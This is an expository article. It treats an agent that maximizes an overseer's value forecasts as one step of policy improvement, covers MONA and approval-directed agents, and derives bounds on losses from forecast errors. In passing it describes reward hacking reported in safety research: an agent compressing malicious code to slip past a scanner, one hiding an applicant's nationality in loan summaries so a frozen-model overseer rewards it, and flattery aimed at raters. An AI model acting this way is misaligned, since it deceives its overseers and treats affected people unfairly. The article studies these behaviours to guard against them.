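# Maximizing an overseer's value forecasts as one step of approximate policy improvement

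## Background: value functions and agents trained on an overseer's forecasts

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Training ordinarily credits later rewards to the earlier actions that led to them, so the agent learns which actions lead to more reward in the long run. Alternatively, an *overseer*, the person, team or model that scores the agent's actions during training, can predict how much reward will follow from each action. The agent then learns to choose the action with the highest prediction.

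An agent that maximizes an overseer's forecasts of long-term value performs one step of policy improvement, a standard operation in reinforcement learning theory. A forecast of long-term value depends on how later actions will be chosen, and the step improves on the policy assumed for those actions. Existing theory therefore gives bounds on how well the agent performs when the forecasts contain errors.

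Two AI safety proposals have this structure. Paul Christiano described the approval-directed agent in 2014. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method developed at Google DeepMind.

### States, actions and values

Suppose a commuter driving home from the office wants a navigation program to choose the roads. The *state* is whatever matters for the next decision, here the junction where the car is. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here a road. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good its immediate result is, here minus the number of minutes that stretch of road takes. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as the commuter's usual choice of road at each junction. μ denotes the overseer's policy and π the agent's.

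A commuter can drive home from the office by three roads. The high street takes 10 minutes to a junction, where the commuter always crosses the market square to get home, which takes another 20. A tunnel from the same junction would take 12. The ring road takes 14 minutes, and a single road then leads home in 12. The motorway takes 5 minutes to its first junction and another 35 to get home, because it runs past the town and the driver has to come back from the next exit. The commuter habitually takes the high street.

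The *state value* V^μ(s) is the total reward to expect from state s when μ chooses every action from there on. At the office it is −30. The *action value* Q^μ(s, a) is the total to expect when the driver first takes action a, whatever the habit would have been, and follows μ afterwards:

Q^μ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V^μ(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that comes next, and E denotes an average over anything left to chance, such as traffic. The discount factor γ is 1 for the drive. Subtracting the state value from the action value gives the *advantage*, Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s), which measures how much the driver gains or loses by departing from the habit once. For the three roads at the office the numbers are these:

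| First road | Minutes on it | Minutes afterwards, by habit | Q^μ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 10 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Ring road | 14 | 12 | −26 | +4 |
| Motorway | 5 | 35 | −40 | −10 |

The *greedy policy* picks the action with the highest action value in every state, so at the office it takes the ring road. Ranking the roads by advantage gives the same choice, because V^μ(s) is the same for every action in a state. An overseer can therefore score an action by its total value or by its improvement on the usual course, and the greedy agent will behave the same way.

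The drive ends after two actions, but many tasks run much longer or have no fixed end. In those tasks, a reward k steps from now counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives an approximate horizon in steps. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. In Murphy's example, where a step lasts a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, or 2 seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, those from step 100 onward carry about 37% of the total weight.

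At γ = 0 the agent is *myopic* and only the immediate reward counts. A myopic driver would take the motorway because its first stretch is short, and would arrive after 40 minutes. When a task has a known number of steps T, the discount factor can be 1, and T replaces 1/(1−γ). Values then depend on how much of the task remains. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value at a given step as the expected cumulative reward from that step to the last.

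### Policy iteration

*Policy iteration* finds an optimal policy by repeating two steps. Each round evaluates the current policy by computing its action values, then replaces it with the greedy policy over those values. On the drive, the first evaluation gives the table above, and the greedy policy switches to the ring road at the office. It also switches to the tunnel at the end of the high street, although the car no longer gets there. The second round evaluates this new policy. The high street is now worth −22, because the 12-minute tunnel follows it, so the greedy policy goes back to the high street. A third round changes nothing, and 22 minutes is the shortest drive. As long as the values are exact, no round makes the policy worse in any state. However, the first round missed the 22-minute route because the commuter's values for the high street assumed that the market square would follow.

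### Agents that act on an overseer's forecasts

Nobody can compute exact action values for writing a large program or running a company, but an experienced overseer can estimate them. A *value forecast*, written Q̂(s, a), is the overseer's prediction of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Each forecast assumes some policy for choosing actions after a, called its *continuation policy*. For example, a commuter who predicts "half an hour by the high street" is assuming that the rest of the route goes through the market square. If the overseer's forecasts assume the overseer's own policy, then Q̂ is an estimate of Q^μ, and ε denotes its largest error over all states and actions. *Foresight* is how well the forecasts match the true long-term values. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q̂ completes one round of policy iteration, in which the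 overseer does the evaluation step, with some error, and the agent does the improvement step.

Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Farquhar and colleagues cite the proposal as a forerunner with a similar conceptual goal.

Christiano's rule maximizes predicted value only if the overseer rates actions on a scale of value. The expected rating is then a value forecast, and the rule is the greedy policy over Q̂. Christiano recommended that the overseer give a higher rating to the action from which they expect better consequences. This fixes the order of the ratings but not the distances between them, which matter when the agent is unsure what the rating will be. In his example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. The agent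 gives the bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether it will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. If the ratings instead measure value, with −1,000 for a collapse, 0 for a safe crossing and −1 for a detour, the expected rating of crossing is −10, below the detour's −1, and the agent takes the detour.

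MONA builds the same idea into a training objective. Farquhar and colleagues released the method in January 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted sum of all the rewards that the agent goes on to collect. MONA puts an approval term in the place of that sum:

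π(s) = the action a that maximizes r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

The first term, r^I, is the instantaneous reward from the environment. The second, r^A, is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training passes no later reward back to the action, so the optimization is as myopic as it would be at γ = 0, and only the overseer's estimate can account for later rewards. In the driving example, r^I for the ring road is −14. If the commuter predicts another 12 minutes after it, r^A is −12, and the sum is −26, as in the table. More generally, when r^A is a forecast of γ · E[ V^μ(s′) ], the two terms add up to Q̂(s, a), and the MONA agent is greedy with respect to the overseer's forecasts.

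The overseer still has to decide which continuation policy to assume. In the most cautious construction that Farquhar and colleagues list, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of an action to the extent that it would help them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options but probably too restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than inventing and executing one. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to assume the agent will carry on and predict how useful the action is, without observing what the agent then does. In terms of policy improvement, the cautious construction improves on the overseer's policy, while the looser one improves on the agent's future behaviour as the overseer imagines it.

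Either way, the approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. It may come from a learned reward model, a panel of human raters or a whole research project, as long as it remains a prediction. If the overseer let the agent finish the task and based approval on the final reward, the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning. Building approval that keeps enough foresight without depending on outcomes is still an open engineering problem, and it is the main subject of a follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

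MONA gives up later rewards to guard against *reward hacking*, behaviour that gets a high measured reward but is not what the designer wanted. It targets hacks in which at least two steps are both necessary for the high return. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money through a computer by sending out malicious code, and that trains against a scanner that looks for such code. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later reward reinforces the compression. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer foresees a benefit, even if the overseer has never considered compression a danger. Daniel Filan, interviewing one of the paper's authors on the podcast AXRP (2025), described the early steps of a hack as investments. They bring little reward when the agent takes them,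 and the overseer will "hopefully" see no special merit in them, so training never strengthens them. But an overseer who mistakes such a step for useful work will reward it. The agent also still has an incentive to make each single action look good, so MONA does not protect against flattery, for example, which can get a high rating within one reply.

### Intended value and measured reward

All of these definitions assume a reward r, which in practice could be either of two things. *Measured reward* is the number that the training system records. *Intended value* is what the designer wants, whether or not any instrument captures it. Heath describes reward hacking as the exploitation of gaps between the two. In the drive-home example, suppose that the navigation program stops its clock once the phone comes within 500 metres of the commuter's house, and that the motorway passes that close 15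 minutes from the office. The motorway's measured value is then −15, which is higher than that of either other road, even though the commuter still takes 40 minutes to get home.

The policy improvement result holds whichever of the two defines V, provided that Q̂ forecasts the same one. If the commuter forecasts the minutes until they are home, the theory bounds the agent's performance measured in those minutes. If the forecast is about the clock, the bound is too, and the agent can fully satisfy it while still on the motorway.

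Farquhar and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which an overseer relies on a prediction market for forecasts. The agent summarizes loan applications and then decides on them. The designer does not want it to use the applicant's nationality, but nationality predicts the recorded outcome. If the agent hides a hint of nationality in the summary, traders who spot it will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will reward the agent based on their prediction. The market price accurately forecasts measured reward but is badly wrong about intended value, and more skilled traders would not fix this.

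MONA can also mix the two quantities. In the simplest set-up, r^I is whatever the environment records, while the overseer may mean r^A as a forecast of intended value. If r^I + r^A is then used to estimate the intended action value, its error is the overseer's forecasting error plus the gap between recorded and intended reward at the current step. A one-step hack therefore counts in this framework as a large error in Q̂ at a single action, and ε must be large enough to cover it.

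## How an exact forecast improves on the overseer by one step

Suppose the overseer's forecasts are exact, so that Q̂(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) for every action in every state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest forecast then does at least as well as the overseer from any starting state. It can do better, but it need not be optimal, because each forecast gives the value of an action when the overseer makes all the later choices.

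A small software project shows both points. At the start, in state A, a developer can add a feature in the routine way or first refactor (reorganize) the existing code. Neither choice gives an immediate reward. The routine way leads to state B, where shipping the feature at once gives a reward of 5 and testing it first gives 7. Refactoring leads to state C, where abandoning the refactoring halfway gives 2 and finishing it gives 10. The project then ends, and γ is 1. The overseer would take the routine way at A, ship at once at B and, if the project reached C, abandon the refactoring.

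| State | Action | Pays now | Leads to | Q^μ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | routine (overseer's choice) | 0 | B | 5 | 0 |
| A | refactor | 0 | C | 2 | −3 |
| B | ship (overseer's choice) | 5 | end | 5 | 0 |
| B | test first | 7 | end | 7 | +2 |
| C | abandon (overseer's choice) | 2 | end | 2 | 0 |
| C | continue | 10 | end | 10 | +8 |

The overseer earns 5. The greedy agent also takes the routine way, because the forecast is 5 for that and 2 for refactoring, but at B it tests first and earns 7. The best possible result is 10, and the agent misses it because the forecast for refactoring is based on the overseer abandoning the work at C.

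### The policy improvement theorem

Let π be the greedy policy over Q^μ. The *policy improvement theorem* states that V^π(s) ≥ V^μ(s) in every state s. The overseer's own action is one of those the agent compares, so the action the agent picks is worth at least as much:

V^μ(s) ≤ Q^μ(s, π(s)) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · E[ V^μ(s′) ]

If the overseer sometimes chooses at random, V^μ(s) is an average of action values, and the highest of them is still at least as large as the average.

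The right-hand side is the value when the agent chooses once and the overseer chooses from then on. The same inequality holds in the next state, s′, so replacing V^μ(s′) with Q^μ(s′, π(s′)) gives the agent a second choice without lowering the total. Each further replacement gives the agent one more choice, and the total never falls. In a task of T steps, the agent makes every choice after T replacements. In a task with no fixed end, the overseer's share is weighted by γ^n after n replacements and shrinks towards zero. In both cases the total ends at V^π(s), which proves the theorem. In the software project, the total is 5 when the overseer makes both choices, 5 when the agent makes only the first, and 7 when the agent makes both.

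The same argument gives a slightly stronger result, V^π(s) ≥ max_a Q^μ(s, a). The agent does at least as well as someone who makes the best possible single departure from the overseer's policy and then returns to it. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun prove this version in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*. They also prove that the largest gap between the new policy's action values and the optimal ones is at most γ times the largest gap for the overseer's policy. At γ = 0.99, this guarantees only that one step closes at least 1% of the gap. The step can close far more, but in a long task the main guarantee is that the agent will not do worse than the overseer.

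### Where the gain comes from

The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact size of the gain. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for any two policies, greedy or not. Writing Adv^μ(s, a) for the advantage Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s), the lemma is:

V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀) = E_π[ Adv^μ(s₀, a₀) + γ · Adv^μ(s₁, a₁) + γ² · Adv^μ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E_π is an average over the states and actions that come up when π acts, so the gain over the overseer is the discounted sum of the overseer's advantages along the agent's path.

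The proof expands the discounted sum of the advantages. On average, the advantage at step t equals the reward at that step, plus γ · V^μ(s_{t+1}), minus V^μ(s_t). In the sum, every V^μ term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the expected discounted sum of the rewards that π collects, which is V^π(s₀), minus V^μ(s₀).

In the software project, the agent's path has advantages of 0 at A and +2 at B, which add up to the difference between the agent's 7 and the overseer's 5. The optimal path has advantages of −3 at A and +8 at C, which add up to the difference between the optimal 10 and the overseer's 5. The agent gains nothing from the +8 at C because it never gets there. If a colleague had already started the refactoring and the agent took over at C, the agent would earn 10, while the overseer would earn 2 from the same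 point.

Kakade and Langford write the sum as an average advantage per step, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). The average is over the states that the new policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. Small improvements can therefore add up over a long task. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose choices are better than the overseer's by an average of 0.05 per step gains 5 in total.

If no action has a positive advantage in any state, the sum in the lemma is zero or negative for every policy, so no policy beats the overseer's policy μ. If μ is not optimal, some action has a positive advantage in some state, but the agent benefits only if its path goes through that state. If testing were impossible at B, the only positive advantage would be at C, which the agent would not reach, so it would earn 5, the same as the overseer.

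### Scoring by value or by advantage

As with the roads home, the greedy agent chooses the same action whether the overseer scores by action value or by advantage. This helps because people may find one kind of score easier to give. Farquhar and colleagues cite research that models human feedback as an advantage function. Their own terms mix the two, though this doesn't affect a MONA agent's choices. They describe the approval r^A as an estimate of the improvement in future prospects, and their appendix uses the term "foresight advantage function", but the formula there is the expected value of the next state, with nothing subtracted.

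The choice between advantages and action values does have an effect if training adds the scores over the whole task, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. With advantages as scores, the routine path with testing gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the refactoring path gets −3 + 8 = 5, so the agent learns to refactor. This follows from the lemma, since the sum of advantages is the total reward minus a constant. With action values as scores, the routine path gets 5 + 7 and the refactoring path gets 2 + 10, so they tie at 12. The scores at A already include what the overseer would earn later, so adding the later scores counts some future reward twice.

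Training on scores that include foresight therefore makes an agent myopic only if it also optimizes each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about process supervision, which rewards each step of the work. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, it favours processes that look good and also lead to a high final reward, which can include multi-step reward hacks.

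### What the two theorems about MONA establish

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about MONA. Both assume that approval equals the expected value of the next state under some fixed policy, and that training finds the highest-scoring action in every state.

Theorem C.3 assumes that the fixed policy is optimal and shows that the MONA agent is optimal too. The performance difference lemma gives a short proof. No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, and the greedy agent always chooses one whose advantage is zero. The advantages along its path add up to zero, so the agent does exactly as well as the optimal policy. In the software project, the forecasts at A for the optimal policy would be 7 for the routine way and 10 for refactoring. The agent would refactor, continue at C and earn 10.

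Farquhar and colleagues describe the theorem as an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy if the approval is good enough. The theorem is of little use as a practical method, because an overseer could hardly supply forecasts that good for a task nobody knows how to do well. It does show that optimizing one step at a time does not in itself make the policy worse, since with perfect optimization any shortfall comes from the forecasts.

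Theorem C.4 covers the more realistic case, in which the fixed policy is that of an expert who may be far from optimal. The sum r^I + r^A is then the expert's action value, so by the policy improvement theorem the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Perfect imitation would reproduce the expert's behaviour and results. Farquhar and colleagues call it a "0-step" improvement and MONA a 1-step improvement, while ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes over the whole task. In the software project, imitation earns 5, MONA earns 7 and ordinary reinforcement learning earns 10.

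That ranking is by task reward, so it reflects quality only if the reward is right. Suppose the 10 at C is the score from an automatic check that a finished refactoring happens to disable. Ordinary reinforcement learning would still pursue the 10, while the MONA agent would choose the 7 if the overseer expects a refactoring to bring only 2. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect ordinary reinforcement learning to collect more reward than MONA in most cases, but also to create an incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

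An agent can beat the overseer whose forecasts it follows when there is a difference between what the overseer does and what they would recognize as better if they stopped to compare. An overseer who knows that testing first is worth 7 could test first, but a developer under time pressure ships out of habit. During training, the agent tries many actions and the overseer can take time to score each of them. Christiano's approval-directed agent relies on the same difference, since its ratings are the ones the overseer would give after long consideration. If an overseer already compares all the options before acting, the greedy agent will only match them.

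### The same step in imitation learning

The idea of training a learner on an expert's long-term values is older than MONA. Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced an algorithm called AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate") in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's demonstrations, and they wanted to improve on methods that only count disagreements with the expert, which treat all mistakes as equally bad. In their example, a car learns to drive near the edge of a cliff. If the expert would just steer straight ahead once the car has gone over, the expert becomes very easy to imitate from then on. A learner that minimizes disagreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

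AggreVaTe instead trains the learner on the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given action onward if the expert makes all the later choices. Cost is negative reward, so the cost-to-go is −Q^μ, and the action that minimizes it is the action that maximizes Q^μ. The algorithm collects its estimates as follows:

1. The learner performs the task with its current policy up to a randomly chosen moment. In the first round, the expert does this part.
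2. At that moment it tries out an action.
3. The expert takes over, finishes the task, and the total cost from the tried action onward becomes one training example.
4. After many such runs, the learner trains on the examples from all rounds so far, and the next round starts with the new policy.

In a simple version of the training step, the learner fits a regression to predict each action's cost-to-go, then takes the action with the lowest prediction. The predicted cost is a Q̂ with the sign reversed, so the learner is acting greedily on Q̂. It matters that the learner's own policy chooses the actions leading up to the tried action, because the performance difference lemma uses the advantages in the states that the learner visits.

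Ross and Bagnell prove that, with unlimited data and enough rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times an average shortfall. The shortfall is how much worse the learner's best available policy is than always taking the action with the lowest cost-to-go. If the learner can represent the greedy policy, the shortfall is zero and the learner does at least as well as the expert, as in Theorem C.4. However, the bound doesn't include how much the learner improves on the expert. Agarwal and his co-authors present AggreVaTe with the expert's advantages in place of the cost-to-go, and their bound includes this gain. The learner beats the expert by 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage that its best available policy could collect, minus a sampling error that shrinks as the expert answers more queries.

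*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes AggreVaTe as a policy improvement step over the expert. It notes that the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert and is optimal if the expert is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues proved the same conclusions for MONA seven years later. MONA's contribution was to use this limited optimization as a protection against reward hacking.

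The two methods also get their values differently. Ross and Bagnell allow the expert to supply an estimate, but in the standard procedure the expert finishes the task and the learner trains on the observed cost. MONA does not allow this. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the standard procedure in their loan experiment, where a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision and its score served as the approval. This approval was accurate only about the recorded reward. The agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the hint.

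An overseer may also be a team whose members would continue the task differently. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) study a learner with several experts and assume at first that it knows each expert's value function. If the learner always follows the expert with the highest value in the current state, it does at least as well as the best single expert. But if one expert is best in every state, the learner just imitates that expert and doesn't improve on it. Liu and colleagues therefore let the learner look one step ahead and take the action with the largest advantage over the best expert's value.

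Suppose a second reviewer joins the software project. This reviewer would also take the routine route and ship, but would finish a refactoring that was already under way. Each reviewer acting alone earns 5. The higher of their two values at C is 10, so the combined forecast for refactoring is 10, and the agent refactors, continues and earns 10. With only the first reviewer's forecasts, the agent earns 7.

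### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds if the forecasts are exact, they all assume the same stated continuation policy, and the agent takes the action with the highest forecast in every state.

An exact forecast must be right about every action, including those the overseer never takes. A developer who always ships at once must still know that testing first would yield 7, and must know what can happen at C without ever having gone there. Experience therefore helps least with the forecasts that an improvement depends on. The agent's choices depend only on which action has the highest forecast, so some errors do no harm, while others can make the agent do worse than the overseer.

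An overseer can easily break the condition on the continuation policy without noticing. Suppose that continuing at C now leads to one more decision, where finishing the job pays 10 but the overseer would give up and earn nothing. Under the overseer's policy, continuing at C is then worth 0 and abandoning is worth 2. If the overseer assumes that policy in every forecast, refactoring still scores 2 at A and the agent still earns 7. But the overseer might give refactoring a 10 at A by assuming it will be completed, then score the choices at C by assuming their own policy. The agent then refactors, abandons the work and earns 2, which is less than the overseer's 5. Each forecast is correct for some way of continuing, but together they are not the action values of any single policy. If the overseer instead assumes that the agent will make the later decisions, the agent is no longer guaranteed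 to improve on the overseer's own policy.

Ross and Bagnell give an example in which the forecasts are exact but the agent cannot act on them. A driver can reach the goal by a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides or by a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road and drives it well. None of the policies the learner can represent would stay on the narrow road, but some would manage the safe one. The expert's cost-to-go is lower for the narrow road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls off. In the performance difference lemma, choosing the narrow road has an advantage of zero, but a later action that the learner cannot avoid has a hugely negative advantage.

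The agent doesn't need to optimize fully to match the overseer. By the lemma, it is enough to avoid actions with a negative advantage in the states it visits. An agent that chooses better actions in most states but worse ones in a few may do worse than the overseer, because its new choices may lead it into those few states more often than the overseer would. For that case, Kakade and Langford proposed that the agent follow the new policy with a small probability at each step and the old one otherwise. If the new policy has a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, a small enough probability is certain to improve on the old policy.

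## How forecast errors turn into lost performance

No overseer's forecasts are exact. Suppose each forecast is off by at most ε, so that |Q̂(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a)| ≤ ε for every action in every state, and the agent still takes the action with the highest forecast. The agent may now do worse than the overseer, but by at most 2ε per step. Over a discounted task, these losses add up to at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99.

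### The loss in a single choice

In some state s, let a* be the action with the highest true value Q^μ and b the action with the highest forecast. If b is not a*, then the overseer's forecast for b was at least as high as the one for a*. In the worst case the forecast for b is ε too high and the forecast for a* is ε too low, so the true values can differ by at most 2ε:

Q^μ(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q^μ(s, a*) − 2ε

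The outer two inequalities come from the limit on the errors, and the middle one from the agent's preference for b. Subtracting V^μ(s) from both ends turns the values into advantages:

Adv^μ(s, b) ≥ max_a Adv^μ(s, a) − 2ε

The best available advantage is never negative, because the overseer's own policy is among the options. The agent's choice therefore has an advantage of at least −2ε. In the software project, accurate forecasts for testing first and for shipping at B would be 7 and 5. Errors of 1 could make both forecasts 6, and the agent might then ship. Smaller errors cannot change its choice.

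Suppose that the overseer has enough experience with their usual action to forecast its value exactly. The agent then chooses a different action only if that action's forecast is at least as high, and that forecast is at most ε too high. The agent therefore loses at most ε compared with the overseer's usual action, which is half the previous bound.

### The loss against the overseer

By the performance difference lemma, the agent's gain over the overseer is the discounted sum of the overseer's advantages along the agent's path. Each of these is at least the best available advantage minus 2ε, so:

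V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀) ≥ E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · ( max_a Adv^μ(s_t, a) − 2ε ) ]

Since the best advantages are never negative, leaving them out can only lower the right-hand side. What remains is −2ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives a floor under the agent's performance from any state:

V^π(s) ≥ V^μ(s) − 2ε/(1−γ)

In a task of T undiscounted steps, the same sum has T terms and the floor is V^μ(s) − 2εT, so the possible loss grows at most linearly with the length of the task. A single bad choice can affect the rest of the task, but Q^μ already includes those effects, assuming the overseer takes over again after that choice.

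Keeping the best advantages in the sum shows when the agent is certain to improve. Let Ā be the discounted average of the best available advantage over the states that the agent visits. Then:

V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀) ≥ (Ā − 2ε)/(1−γ)

The bound guarantees an improvement only if Ā is larger than 2ε. At γ = 0.99 and Ā = 0.05, errors of 0.01 reduce the guaranteed gain from 5 to 3, and errors of 0.025 reduce it to zero. With larger errors the agent may still improve on the overseer, but the bound no longer rules out a loss.

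Ā also depends on the errors, since they affect which states the agent reaches. In the software project, errors of 1.5 could bring the forecasts for the routine way and for refactoring to 3.5 each. The agent might then refactor, which has an advantage of −3. At C, errors of 1.5 are too small to make abandoning look as good as continuing, so the agent continues and earns 10, although the bound guarantees only 5 − 2 · 1.5 · 2 = −1. With errors of 4, the agent could also choose wrongly at C, so it might refactor, abandon the work and earn 2.

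Kakade and Langford's guarantee for mixing an old policy with a new one also covers a complete switch. By switching, the agent gains at least (A − 2γm)/(1−γ), where A is the new policy's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and m is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. The penalty, 2γm/(1−γ), has the same form as the one for forecast errors, but it arises even when every value is exact.

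### The loss against the best possible policy

The overseer's own policy may be far from optimal. Let V* be the state value under an optimal policy, and let G be the overseer's largest gap to it, the maximum of V*(s) − V^μ(s) over all states. A bound on the agent's gap to V* combines G with the forecast errors.

After its first action, the agent reaches some next state, and from there it can fall short of the overseer by at most 2ε/(1−γ). One step of discounting turns this into 2γε/(1−γ), so:

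V^π(s) ≥ Q^μ(s, π(s)) − 2γε/(1−γ)

The first action itself is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. Adding the two losses gives 2ε + 2γε/(1−γ), which equals 2ε/(1−γ):

V^π(s) ≥ max_a Q^μ(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ)

It remains to compare max_a Q^μ(s, a) with the optimum. One candidate for the maximum is the action that an optimal policy would take in s. If the overseer takes over after it, the total falls short of V*(s) only from the next state onward, by at most G there and so by at most γG as seen from s. Therefore max_a Q^μ(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − γG, and:

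V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ γG + 2ε/(1−γ)

The term γG arises because every forecast is of the value when the overseer chooses all actions after the first, so it remains even if ε is zero. The other term is the performance lost by choosing worse actions because of forecast errors, at most 2ε per step over an effective 1/(1−γ) steps. More accurate forecasts of Q^μ reduce only this term.

In the software project, the overseer's largest gap is 8, at C, and the agent's largest gap with exact forecasts is 3, at A. Because the project is undiscounted, the overseer's largest gap with one fewer step left replaces γG, and 2εT replaces 2ε/(1−γ).

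*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives an inequality with the same structure for agents that optimize over more than one step. The new policy's gap is at most a discounted version of the old policy's gap plus error terms, including one for an imperfect greedy step.

### A one-state task that attains the bound

A very small task shows that the factor 2/(1−γ) cannot be lowered. It has a single state and two actions, working and idling, both of which lead back to the same state. Working pays 2ε each time and idling pays nothing. The overseer always works, which is optimal and worth 2ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the numbers are these:

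| Action | Pays now | Q^μ | Forecast error | Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (overseer's choice) | 0.02 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 1.99 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.98 | +0.01 | 1.99 |

Idling is worth 1.98 because Q^μ assumes that the overseer goes back to work at the next step. The overseer's policy is worth 2.0, and an error of about half a percent in each forecast turns this difference of 0.02 into a tie, which allows the agent to idle. The agent then returns to the same state and faces the same tie, so it can idle forever and earn 0. The loss is then 2.0, which is exactly 2ε/(1−γ).

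Breaking ties in favour of the overseer's usual action would prevent the loss here, but it would not allow a smaller constant, because a slightly higher forecast for idling would make the agent idle anyway. The overseer is optimal in this task, so G is zero and the example attains both the bound against the optimum and the bound against the overseer. If the task ends after T undiscounted steps, the overseer earns 2εT and the agent can again earn nothing, which attains the finite version.

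The loss is this large because the error favours the wrong action at every step. In a long task where the overseer's errors vary from state to state, the agent would lose less than the bound allows. But an overseer who undervalues some kind of work, such as testing or documentation, makes the same error each time that work is an option.

### Errors measured against the optimal values

Much of the literature measures the error of a value estimate against the optimal values instead of those of an overseer. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered an agent that knows the immediate rewards and the probabilities of each next state but has only an estimate V̂ of the optimal state values. In each state it takes the action that maximizes r(s, a) + γ · E[ V̂(s′) ]. If V̂ is within ε_V of V* in every state, then:

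V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε_V/(1−γ)

The proof looks at the state z where the agent loses most. Call that loss L, let a be an optimal action in z and b the agent's choice. The agent's calculation put b at least level with a. Replacing V̂ with V* changes each side of that comparison by at most γε_V, so in terms of optimal values b is at most 2γε_V worse than a. After b, the agent reaches a new state and can lose at most L from there, because L is the largest loss anywhere. Therefore:

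L ≤ 2γε_V + γL

Solving for L gives the bound. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the two terms on the right "policy mismatch" and "value propagation". He notes that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis derived the same bound independently in 1996, and he gives the factor as 198 at γ = 0.99.

The γ in the numerator appears because the agent knows the immediate reward and errs only about the value of the next state. That value is discounted by one step, so an error of ε_V in it changes an action's score by at most γε_V. The losses add up to at most 2ε_V · (γ + γ² + …), with no undiscounted first term. In a task of T undiscounted steps, the equivalent bound is 2ε_V · (T − 1), since nothing remains to forecast after the last action. When the errors are in the action values, Singh and Yee's bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ), without the γ. The two bounds are close in long tasks,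 with factors of 198 and 200 at γ = 0.99, compared with 2 and 4 at γ = 0.5. Bertsekas had published the looser factor for state values in 1987.

The same adjustment applies when comparing the agent with the overseer. If the agent knows the immediate rewards and next-state probabilities, and its state values are within ε_V of V^μ, it loses at most 2γε_V/(1−γ) relative to the overseer. Kakade and Langford state this version and credit it to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. They add that such methods do not guarantee any improvement.

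Whether a MONA agent benefits from the γ depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval r^A. In the one-state task, both actions lead to the same state, so the correct approval is 1.98 for both. The errors in the table amount to an approval of 1.97 for working and 1.99 for idling. An overseer who judged only the next state would give both actions the same approval, even if that approval was wrong, and the reward of 0.02 would then make the agent work. But an overseer who scores actions directly can rate two actions differently even when their consequences are the same.

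In practice, nobody can compute Singh and Yee's bound directly, because ε_V depends on the unknown optimal values. They point to a substitute that Porteus published in 1971. It compares the estimate V̂(s) for each state with the best value that one step of lookahead gives, max_a { r(s, a) + γ · E[ V̂(s′) ] }. If the two never differ by more than D, then ε_V is at most D/(1−γ) and the loss is at most 2γD/(1−γ)², or 19,800 · D at γ = 0.99. Anyone who can predict the next state can therefore check the guarantee, but it is only informative if the estimates agree with one another extremely closely.

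Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted reward does not always mean that an agent came close to succeeding. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and γ is 0.9. At the start, reaching the goal is worth about 0.00003, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost no discounted reward. A bound on lost value is useful only if the rewards and the discount factor reflect how much success matters.

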